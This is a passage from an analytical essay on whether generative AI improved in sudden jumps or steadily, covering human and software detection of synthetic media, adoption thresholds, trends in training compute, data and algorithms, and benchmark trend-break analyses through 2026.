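Psychologists have a standard model of discrimination that explains why such scores can drop quickly even when generators improve steadily. Suppose each item gives the judge an impression of artificiality. Human items vary in this impression, and so do machine-made ones, but machine-made ones seem more artificial on average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). If the two kinds are equally common and the judge favours neither answer,

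accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The table shows what happens if each new generation of a generator halves the distance.

| Generation | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 69% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 55% |

Each generation improves on the one before by the same proportion, but the second lowers judges' scores by only two points, because nearly everybody still sees its flaws. The next two lower them by 14 and 15 points. After that the scores level off, because they cannot fall below 50% unless people misread the clues. With 400 judgements the margin of error is about five points, so an experiment of that size could barely tell the sixth generation from a perfect one.

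Someone who tried the second generation and then the fifth would see detection fall from near certainty to little better than guessing. Lavan and colleagues tested two ElevenLabs products in the same month and measured a d′ of 1.30 for the generic voices and 0.10 for the clones, so people could tell the generic voices from human ones but could barely do so with the clones.

How accuracy declines depends on how the distance, d′, shrinks. If d′ fell in equal steps from 4 to 3, 2, 1 and 0, accuracy would go from 98% to 93%, 84%, 69% and 50%, with the largest drop last. In the ideal-judge calculation, halving the reducible loss cuts d′ only by a factor of about 1.4, so detection declines more slowly. Accuracy should also decline more slowly for mixed collections of pictures than for any single kind, since different pictures cross the threshold at different times. This may partly explain why the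 image tests show no collapse in accuracy, even though some individual images fool most viewers.

### Experts and detection software

Experts detect fake speech better than the public does, but not reliably. Malinka and colleagues tested two of the three people who then regularly did forensic voice comparison in the Czech Republic, and compared them with 82 untrained listeners who had heard the same English recordings. The study used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a listener misses fakes or flags genuine speech. On the cruder fakes from the 2022 system, the examiners scored 0.97 and the public 0.92. The gap was larger on the more convincing fakes from ElevenLabs, where the examiners scored 0.79 and the public 0.48.

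In Czech, their working language, the two examiners made opposite mistakes. One classified all 16 genuine sentences correctly but caught only 4 of the 16 from ElevenLabs. The other caught all 16 fakes but also labelled 11 genuine sentences synthetic. Both were right about two-thirds of the time. They were unsure of nearly all their wrong answers, so they would probably have declined to commit themselves in court.

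One examiner then analysed the Czech recordings with the usual professional software, which estimates how strongly a recording supports the claim that a particular person spoke. Two of the four ElevenLabs recordings scored within the range of the genuine ones, and the examiner did not flag either as possibly synthetic. The software compares voices but does not test whether a human produced the speech, so a good clone can count as evidence that the real person spoke.

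Software built to detect fakes often does much better than people. Microsoft's detector correctly identified more than 95% of both the real and the AI-made pictures. This shows that generated pictures still differ systematically from photographs, even if viewers cannot see how. But detectors can fail completely on unfamiliar systems. Baroudi and colleagues tested a standard speech detector from the research literature on Qwen3-TTS, using four kinds of recording and two cloning methods. In seven of the eight combinations, the detector flagged real recordings at least as often as clones.

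### When a product becomes good enough

Mollick's argument about thresholds concerns usefulness rather than deception. In *Gradually, then Suddenly*, Mollick describes asking AI to transcribe columns of data from an old PDF and graph them. GPT-4 had done badly on similar tasks earlier in the year, but GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were almost flawless, and Mollick decided to delegate such work from then on. A worker who has to check and correct everything may save no time, so a modest fall in the error rate can make a useless assistant worth using every day.

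A tool can cross the threshold of use by becoming more convenient, not only by becoming more intelligent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write and run small programs beside the conversation, but GPT-4 had already offered a more powerful version of this for over a year. Mollick found Claude's version faster and easier, and thinks this convenience alone was enough to cross the threshold. The threshold also depends on the user. Video that impresses a casual viewer may be useless to film-makers, who need control over each shot and a tool that fits how they work.

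Anyone could compare a digital camera's resolution with a Polaroid's. Mollick admits that with AI, the moment a threshold is crossed is hard to measure and often a matter of "experience and vibes". This makes the argument difficult to test, since one can always find a threshold after a product has succeeded. His advice to keep a list of tasks that AI can almost do, and to retry them with each new model, partly answers this objection.

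Use of ChatGPT jumped suddenly without a comparable jump in the underlying model, which fits Mollick's point about convenience well. OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to selected developers from June 2020 and, from November 2021, to almost anyone who signed up. It built ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training in early 2022. In November 2022 it added training in conversation and put the result on a free web page. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by the following January.

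The evidence doesn't fit well with the idea that use took off when machines began to pass for people. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 test, GPT-3.5 convinced players that it was human no more often than ELIZA did. Millions of people evidently wanted help from a program even though they could easily tell it was a program. Similarly, when OpenAI added image generation to ChatGPT in March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported a million new users in one hour, yet viewers could still identify four-fifths of the model's portraits as machine-made.

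ChatGPT's later growth was much smoother. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 400 million in February 2025 and 800 million that October. The number doubled about every eight months, through several generations of models. Growth had slowed by February 2026, when ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, as it must when a product reaches a large share of the world's internet users.

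In AI music, by contrast, supply has grown much faster than listening. Deezer counted about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, or 10% of new uploads. The count rose to 20,000 in April, 30,000 in September, 50,000 in November and 60,000, or 39% of uploads, in January 2026. Growth over that year was fast but continuous. Deezer only began publishing these counts when it introduced its detector, so there are no earlier figures to show whether uploads jumped when Suno and Udio first produced convincing songs.

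Deezer also reported in 2025 that such tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent, made by automated accounts to collect royalties. The uploads therefore show that passable songs have become cheap to make, but they are poor evidence that the songs are good enough for listeners to choose.

The marketing firm Graphite ran a detector on 65,000 English-language articles published online between 2020 and May 2025. The share classified as mainly AI-written reached 39% within a year of ChatGPT's release and passed half in November 2024. It had been roughly level since May 2024, although the models kept improving. This pattern would fit a threshold at which models became good enough for one kind of work, such as cheap articles meant to attract search traffic, after which publishers largely exhausted the demand. But the detector may also miss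 more of the newer models' output, in which case the plateau is partly an illusion.

### Slower spread through the economy

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such figures are a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, developing products and adopting those products. In Narayanan's example, the large language model is the invention and a code editor built on it is the product. Adoption begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and goes further when people and organisations change how they work to suit the tools.

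Each stage has its own pace. A laboratory can release a better model in months, but a hospital has to show that a product is safe, train its staff and satisfy regulators before relying on it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect use in safety-critical fields to lag decades behind what the technology can do. They also distrust exam scores as predictors of economic effects, because a high score is evidence of progress in methods but does not prove that anyone has built a useful product.

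ChatGPT's rapid growth does not contradict this, because people can open an account and rarely use it. In August 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed working-age Americans and found that nearly 40% had used generative AI. By that measure it had spread faster than the personal computer did, but they estimated that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

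Mollick's thresholds and this slow spread are compatible if different users have different thresholds. A student who wants a draft can start the day a model becomes good enough, while an insurer may need years of evidence that errors are rare. Across millions of users, adoption would then rise gradually even if each user switched abruptly. The two views differ more about professional work in which mistakes do little harm. Mollick expects people to change their habits there as soon as a tool works, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to take much longer to adapt.

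Their prediction does not depend on whether the models improve suddenly or steadily. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, which *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* calls strange. It suggests that readers persuaded by one weak release may have misunderstood the essay. By the same reasoning, one unexpectedly strong release would not refute their view.

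## Growth in computing power, data and algorithms

If computing power, data and algorithms together crossed a threshold around 2020, at least one of them might have increased sharply then. Developers' use of computing power is fairly well documented. The records for data are less complete, and nobody can measure progress in algorithms directly.

### Training compute

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that the compute used to train notable models (influential, record-setting or widely used ones) grew about 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024. Epoch AI also tested whether a change in growth rate, a sudden jump or continually accelerating growth fitted the data better than steady exponential growth. None of them clearly fitted better, though an acceleration remained possible.

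Growth in compute for the ten largest models at any time slowed to about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, compared with 5.3-fold a year over the whole period. One possible explanation is that early experiments were small for the hardware available, so researchers could scale them up easily until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Growth in the largest language models also slowed, to about fivefold a year from mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest models in other areas of AI. GPT-3 therefore came at the end of a period of unusually fast growth, and people who first noticed language models in 2020 saw the results of several years of catching up at once.

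GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI describes this as a tenfold increase over earlier models, but it was an eightfold increase over Google's PaLM, which had used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP eleven months earlier. At four- to fivefold growth a year, an eightfold increase should take about 1.4 years, so by AI Impacts' formula GPT-4 was only half a year early. GPT-4 also followed a lull after GPT-3. Extending the trend from GPT-3 at four- to fivefold a year gives a largest model of 1 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release, a range that includes GPT-4.

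In a second lull, which lasted nearly two years, almost every leading model used about as much compute as GPT-4 or less. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes headlines in late 2024 that said scaling was dead, and the disappointment with GPT-4.5 the following February. That month xAI released Grok 3, the first model in Epoch AI's database above 10^26 FLOP. Its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. That is 25 times GPT-4's compute, 28 months after GPT-4, or fourfold growth a year.

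Spending comes in bursts for mundane reasons. Algorithms keep improving, so a developer that waits gets more from the same compute. A cluster costs around ten times as much as the training run it makes possible, because the chips last for years and a run uses them for only months. Developers also need time to secure chips and solve the engineering problems of a larger run. Many of these constraints affect all the major developers at once, so a two-year pause is weak evidence that scaling has stopped working.

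Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and chip performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that compute grows 5.2-fold a year, with higher spending accounting for roughly three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

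The clearest surge came in the supply of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing power of newly added AI chips grew at a rate of about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The 2023 surge seems to have been a reaction to the breakthroughs that made generative AI famous. It cannot have caused them, because it came after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

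Larger training runs don't explain all the recent gains. backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has said most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. A reply points out that the largest models may well have used more, but Anthropic's statement included some models that advanced the state of the art.

### Data

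Training sets grew enormously in every medium:

| Medium | Earlier system | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Text | GPT-2 (2019): about 9 billion tokens | Llama 3 (2024): 15 trillion tokens |
| Images | BigGAN (2018): 1.3 million pictures | Stable Diffusion (2022): a collection of about 2 billion captioned pictures |
| Speech | Tacotron 2 (2017): 25 hours | VALL-E (2023): 60,000 hours |
| Music | Jukebox (2020): 1.2 million songs | Suno (2024): tens of millions of recordings |

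For images and speech, the kind of data changed along with the amount. BigGAN learned from pictures that people had sorted into categories for research, and Tacotron 2 from recordings of one professional speaker. Stable Diffusion used pictures from the web with whatever text their publishers had attached, and VALL-E used audiobooks that volunteers had read and a speech recogniser had transcribed. The move from hand-made collections to the web is probably the best candidate for a threshold in data, but it happened in stages. The first DALL·E had already used 250 million captioned images in January 2021.

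A shortage of text may soon limit the growth of training data. According to Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI estimates that the stock of high-quality human text is about 300 trillion tokens and that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that language datasets double in size every eight months. At that rate, a training set the size of Llama 3's would grow to 300 trillion tokens by early 2027.

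Developers have responded by filtering web text more carefully, paying people to produce new material, and training models on text from other models (synthetic data). Anson Ho notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Surge AI, which sells human-made training data, had passed $1 billion in revenue by August 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute.

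Gains from better data can easily be mistaken for gains from better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one public recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of these and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest text to the newest was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest was equivalent to a 3.7-fold increase. Making both changes was equivalent to about a 15-fold increase, well below the 44-fold increase that would result if the two gains multiplied.

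GPT-3 used about 30,000 times more compute than these experiments, and the balance may be different at that scale. Small models have little capacity to waste on low-quality text, so they probably benefit more from clean text. Patel and Han also think that better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. An experiment with small models would show little of this benefit.

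### Four changes of method

The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, replaced long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) as the standard design for processing language. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. The summary loses details along the way, and each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer compares each token directly with all the earlier ones. During training it can process every position in a passage at once, which suits graphics chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel.

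Diffusion did something similar for images. In the older GANs, one network made pictures while another tried to tell them from real ones. Training was unstable, and the first network often ended up making only a few kinds of picture that passed as real. Diffusion models instead learn to estimate the noise in a picture, a simple prediction task that developers can scale up much more reliably.

Classifier-free guidance, which two Google researchers described in a short workshop paper in 2021, made diffusion models follow captions. Developers delete the caption from perhaps a tenth of the training examples, so that the model learns to predict noise both with and without one. To generate a picture, the program makes both predictions at each step and exaggerates the difference:

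guided prediction = ε(x) + w [ε(x, c) − ε(x)]

Here x is the noisy picture, c is the caption and ε is the model's estimate of the noise. Setting w to 1 gives the model's ordinary prediction for that caption, and a common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5. Higher values give cleaner pictures that match the caption better but vary less. People prefer the guided pictures even though they imitate the training data less closely. Guidance doesn't change the model's loss, so no scaling curve could have predicted the improvement.

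In December 2021, eleven months after the first DALL·E, OpenAI introduced GLIDE, an image generator that combined diffusion with guidance. Human judges found its pictures more realistic than DALL·E's 87% of the time, although the two systems had used roughly the same training compute. The improvement is perhaps the strongest candidate for a technical jump in this period, because extra training compute cannot explain it.

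Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks lets models learn without copying human answers, but it depended on earlier progress because it can reinforce only successful attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in a batch of 64. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is 47%. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning started to work partly because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Steady improvement in one kind of training could therefore have made another kind useful fairly suddenly.

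### How much algorithms contributed

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as a saving in compute. If a new method needs a third of the compute to match an old one, the gain is threefold. Estimates of the yearly gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates a 1.6-fold gain, holding data and model size fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds four- to eightfold using Meta's Llama models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its 60-fold estimate on the least compute anyone has used to match a given level of capability. Developers who catch up this way may have had help from the leaders' published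 methods and outputs. Ho, who calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", guesses tenfold when training after the initial stage of text prediction is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

Ho and others estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) later examined which inventions produced the gains. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. Most features improved efficiency less than twofold. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, improved it 7.9-fold at this small scale, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual gains.

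They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. This happens whenever two methods have different scaling exponents. If the reducible loss falls as C^−a for the LSTM and as C^−b for the transformer, with b larger than a, then

gain ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

where C is the LSTM's compute. If a were two-thirds of b, for instance, a thousand times more compute would increase the gain tenfold.

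Extrapolation to the training runs of 2023 suggests that the switch to transformers increased algorithmic efficiency 352-fold. Replacing OpenAI's 2020 rule for model size with Chinchilla's contributed another 3.7-fold gain, and all other changes contributed 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress was more "punctuated" than a smooth exponential suggests.

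Whether this counts as a jump depends on when the benefit arrived. They estimate that at 2017 levels of compute, the transformer was worth about a 77-fold increase in compute, or roughly three years of growth at four- to fivefold a year. That is a substantial discontinuity by the standards of most fields, but far below the ten years that AI Impacts requires. The rest of the gain came as developers trained larger transformers, so efficiency measured against LSTMs kept rising smoothly after 2017, even without further inventions.

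Whether efficiency appears to grow can depend entirely on the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models are transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. By the same extrapolation, their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year as developers scale them up, but it stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers.

Ho points out that the estimates for recent models extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, which stop at 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs' results. And 22,000 is still 6.5 times larger than 3,360, though better data could perhaps account for the difference. Ho adds that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than inventions that help only at scale.

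*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that causation may run the other way. Researchers may have developed methods that suit large training runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth had stalled, they might have found more methods that help small models. If so, the record doesn't show how quickly algorithms would have improved without it.

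The study also stops in 2023, before the first reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning made answers more expensive but was equivalent to a tenfold increase in initial training compute, which is another year and a half of compute growth.

### Why four media improved together

Text, image, music and speech generation all advanced within a few years, probably because they had much in common rather than because each crossed a separate threshold. GPT-3, Jukebox, the first DALL·E and VALL-E all used transformers, and developers soon extended diffusion from images to sound and video. Developers ran nearly all these systems on the same kinds of chip and took most of their data from the web. Progress in one medium also directly helped others. For example, Stable Diffusion processes captions with a text component that OpenAI had trained and released for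 another purpose.

Ideas also spread between laboratories within months, so progress in the four media is closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen, Midjourney's public test version and Stable Diffusion all appeared between April and August 2022. VALL-E relied on an audio compressor that Meta researchers had published less than three months earlier. Four months after OpenAI previewed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model.

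Fast growth in compute makes it even less surprising that convincing text, pictures and songs arrived at nearly the same time. If one medium needs a hundred times as much compute as another to pass for human work, it lags by less than three years when compute grows fivefold a year, but by more than eleven years when compute grows 1.5-fold a year. Steady exponential growth can therefore carry several quite different tasks past their thresholds in quick succession, without a jump in any input.

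### The price of steady progress

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord argues that these smooth trends are much less impressive given their cost. Moving from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, took about 70 times more compute each time for a noticeable improvement. Computer scientists usually regard exponentially growing resource needs as a sign of a brute-force method. Ord thinks AI's progress has been impressive per year but poor per dollar, and that the scaling laws are evidence of poor but predictable returns. He allows that a model's financial value may rise much faster than its accuracy, which could justify the spending.

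Ord's argument implies that the smooth trend over time depended on investors spending several times more each year, as well as on the technology itself. Investors may not be able to keep increasing their spending at this rate for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at five of the largest cloud companies was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

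Because growth in compute depends on spending, a sudden jump is easier to foresee. A developer that wants a training run far larger than any before must first order the chips and find the electricity, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Spending also limits the size of the jump. At a growth rate of fivefold a year, a ten-year discontinuity in compute would require a training run about ten million times larger than the previous record. If the record run had cost only $50 million, this one would cost $500 trillion at the same prices, several times the yearly output of the world economy.

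Smaller jumps can still surprise outsiders, because companies often keep the size of their training runs secret. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raises the possibility that the leap in ability with Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 came from an unusually large increase in compute that the company could not sustain. Developers have recently become a little more open. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a chart of Anthropic's loss by date, a month after OpenAI published its own. Loss falls over time in both charts, but neither includes reinforcement learning, which has driven many of the recent gains.

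A technical jump can come with much less warning. Classifier-free guidance needed no new data centre, and few people outside the field would have noticed the paper. Ord ends by imagining that someone discovers a design that scales much better than today's and trains it with all the computing power the industry has built. He says that algorithmic refinements have so far lowered the cost of progress without changing how steeply that cost rises, but Gundlach and colleagues' evidence suggests that the transformer did change how steeply it rises.

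If this is right, a discovery of this kind causes a larger jump the later it comes. If researchers had first tried a transformer in 2023, they would have got the whole 352-fold gain at once, equal to about four years of growth in compute. Someone who had tracked every chip sale could have estimated how much compute was available to use with such an idea, but not when researchers would find it.

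## Language-model test scores over time

Language models could have improved in jumps even while their inputs (chips, text and algorithms) grew steadily. To find out whether they did, we need scores from successive models on the same tests. Several such records exist, but none covers the whole period since 2020 well.

### The argument over GPT-3

The 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano included an argument over whether GPT-3 had been a jump. One participant tried to settle it with a chart of results on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text that researchers had long used to compare language models. The participant estimated by eye that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend.

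Researchers usually give Penn Treebank results as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 scored 35.8 in February 2019 and GPT-3 scored 20.5 in May 2020, so the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02 nats per word in 15 months.

A lead of one or two years is well below the ten that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. The estimate is also rough, because the trend line combines results that are not quite comparable. Most earlier record-holding models had trained on the training text supplied with the test, while GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not.

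The reply was that perplexity had little to do with GPT-3's impact, because people were surprised by new abilities that a perplexity chart did not show. This is plausible, since Du and colleagues later found that some exam scores stayed at chance level until loss fell below a threshold. But it also makes the jump much harder to measure. If researchers did not test for an ability before GPT-3, they have no earlier trend from which to estimate how many years early it arrived.

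### Putting many tests on one scale

Any single test soon stops being useful. One that can distinguish GPT-3 from GPT-4 is too easy for the models of 2026, and one that challenges those would have given both older models a score near zero. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that

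expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best reproduce all the known scores.

Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a = 1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty. Model B scores 90% on the easy test, which puts it 2.2 units above A, and 10% on the hard test, which puts it 2.2 units below that test's difficulty. Model C scores 50% on the hard test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty and is 4.4 units above A's, although A and C never took the same test.

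The index's units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Anthropic keeps its own version, which METR calls AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal tests. Few tests link AECI to the public index, so scores on the two scales are not directly comparable.

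A straight line on such a scale partly results from the method. The formula assumes that one number can sum up a model's ability, and that scores follow an S-shaped curve as that ability rises. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, also suspects a bias towards straight lines, because people write new tests in response to the latest models and developers train models with the tests in mind.

The index is also imprecise for early models. In a version that Epoch AI extended back before 2023, GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 (90% interval 104 to 122), and the best model before it, released less than seven weeks earlier, scores 110.0 (94 to 127). The difference would be a large jump just before ChatGPT, but the intervals overlap so much that there may have been no jump.

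### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, uses a scale with more familiar units. It gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds out how long skilled people take over each one. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete a task, and β sets how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

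The earliest models in METR's estimates are GPT-2, with a horizon of about 2 seconds, and GPT-3, with about 9 seconds. The horizon doubled 2.2 times in 15 months, or once every seven months, the same rate METR originally found for 2019 to early 2025. By this measure GPT-3 was on trend, but the check is weak because METR used both models to fit the trend, and because a task that takes a person a few seconds usually involves only one small decision.

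*METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. Developers will then have less room to increase that share.

Measured against a trend of tenfold growth a year, even the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is a small discontinuity. The increase was 1.3 doublings, which would have taken 4.7 months on that trend but took 2.4, so Opus 4.6 was just over two months ahead of the trend.

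Long horizons are hard to measure. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of failures, and adding longer tasks means paying skilled people to spend days on each. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

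### Testing for a break in the trend

Two lines always fit a set of points at least as well as one, so a statistical test has to decide whether the improvement justifies the extra complexity. A common rule is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

where n is the number of points, S is the sum of the squared errors and k is the number of quantities fitted. The lowest value wins. Bending a line once adds two quantities, the date of the bend and the new slope. With 23 points, the bend must therefore reduce the squared error by about a quarter to be worth adding.

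In its April 2026 report on whether capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI used this rule to place a possible bend, but compared the candidate curves by how well they forecast. It tried eight:

| Curve | What it implies about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | A constant rate |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump, a new rate, or both |
| A line with at most one bend | A new rate from a date chosen by the BIC |
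| A line with a logarithmic term | A rate that rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | A rate that rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | A rate that rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | A rate that rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | A score that becomes infinite on a particular date |

The researchers fitted each curve to the early part of the data, used it to predict the later scores, then added one more point and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used scores up to June 2024. The researchers chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months, which guards against favoring flexible curves that fit the past well but forecast badly.

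The researchers applied the procedure to four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only record-breaking models or only the main numbered releases from three large developers. The broad conclusions were the same each time.

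On the first three measures, the separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall, but on WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. However, the WeirdML scores covered only about a year before the reasoning models, which is too little to detect a bend in the trend reliably.

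The evidence that progress became faster is stronger than the evidence for a break at one particular moment. On each of the three measures, several curves that steepen gradually performed about as well as the two lines. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have used the best-performing curve, because OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models until that September. To check how close the results were, Epoch AI left out individual points or short stretches of data and looked at whether a different curve then performed best. It describes this technique as approximate and not a formal test.

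The cause is also uncertain. Around the same time, developers began to use more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning, and gave them more compute to spend on each answer. These changes overlap too much to separate their effects using a chart of scores. Moreover, when Epoch AI earlier estimated the date from the data, it placed the ECI's acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. For time horizons, it found a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

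### How big the reasoning jump was

In the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released in December 2024, scored 142.7. The best non-reasoning model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, had come out six days earlier and scored 135.2. The 7.5-point gap equals about a year and a quarter of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year.

The scores have margins of error, and if o1 were at the bottom of its 90% interval and Gemini 2.0 Flash at the top of its own, the gap would be 4 points, or eight months of progress. The gap also depends on which release counts as the jump. When o1-mini and o1-preview appeared in September 2024, the two fitted lines were only 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress. The first reasoning models were therefore perhaps as far ahead of their trend as GPT-3 had been on the Penn Treebank, and far less than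 ten years ahead.

Even the rate of 6 points a year is open to dispute. Epoch AI starts the non-reasoning trend line at GPT-4, which scored about 3 points above the line when it came out. The record then rose by only 0.3 points in almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus appeared in February 2024. Over the following year, up to GPT-4.5, the record among non-reasoning models alone rose by 11.1 points. At 11 points a year, o1's lead shrinks to about eight months, and the later rate of 14 points a year is only a quarter faster.

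That calculation probably overcorrects, because progress measured from the end of a lull looks unusually fast. Later non-reasoning models may also have learned from the outputs of reasoning models. But the best non-reasoning score had already risen by 3.5 points in the four months before July 2024, or about 11 points a year, when no reasoning model was publicly available. This fits Epoch AI's earlier date of April 2024. Reasoning models clearly scored higher when they arrived, but much of the acceleration may have begun without them.

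An acceleration matters more than the initial jump if it lasts. If the trend for non-reasoning models had continued, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 146. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, a level the old trend would have taken more than four additional years to reach. Most of that lead built up over two years of faster progress.

### The records of 2026

Several models released in 2026 seemed to jump above even the faster trend. The first was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Anthropic tested for an acceleration by fitting two lines to its internal index. With Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, as the point where the slope changes, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3.

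The ratio is so high because the second line covers only two months. Mythos Preview scored roughly 8 points more than Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken about six months at the old rate. This fits either a fourfold acceleration or a one-time gain worth four extra months of progress, followed by a return to the old rate, and only scores from later models could be used to tell which happened.

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* offers several explanations for the result besides an unusually large increase in training compute. The result may have been a fluke, or Anthropic may have caught up after lagging on the ECI. Models may be learning general skills that make long tasks progressively easier, or AI may already be speeding up Anthropic's research. Mythos's price supports the compute explanation. It cost users about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests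 it was about five times larger.

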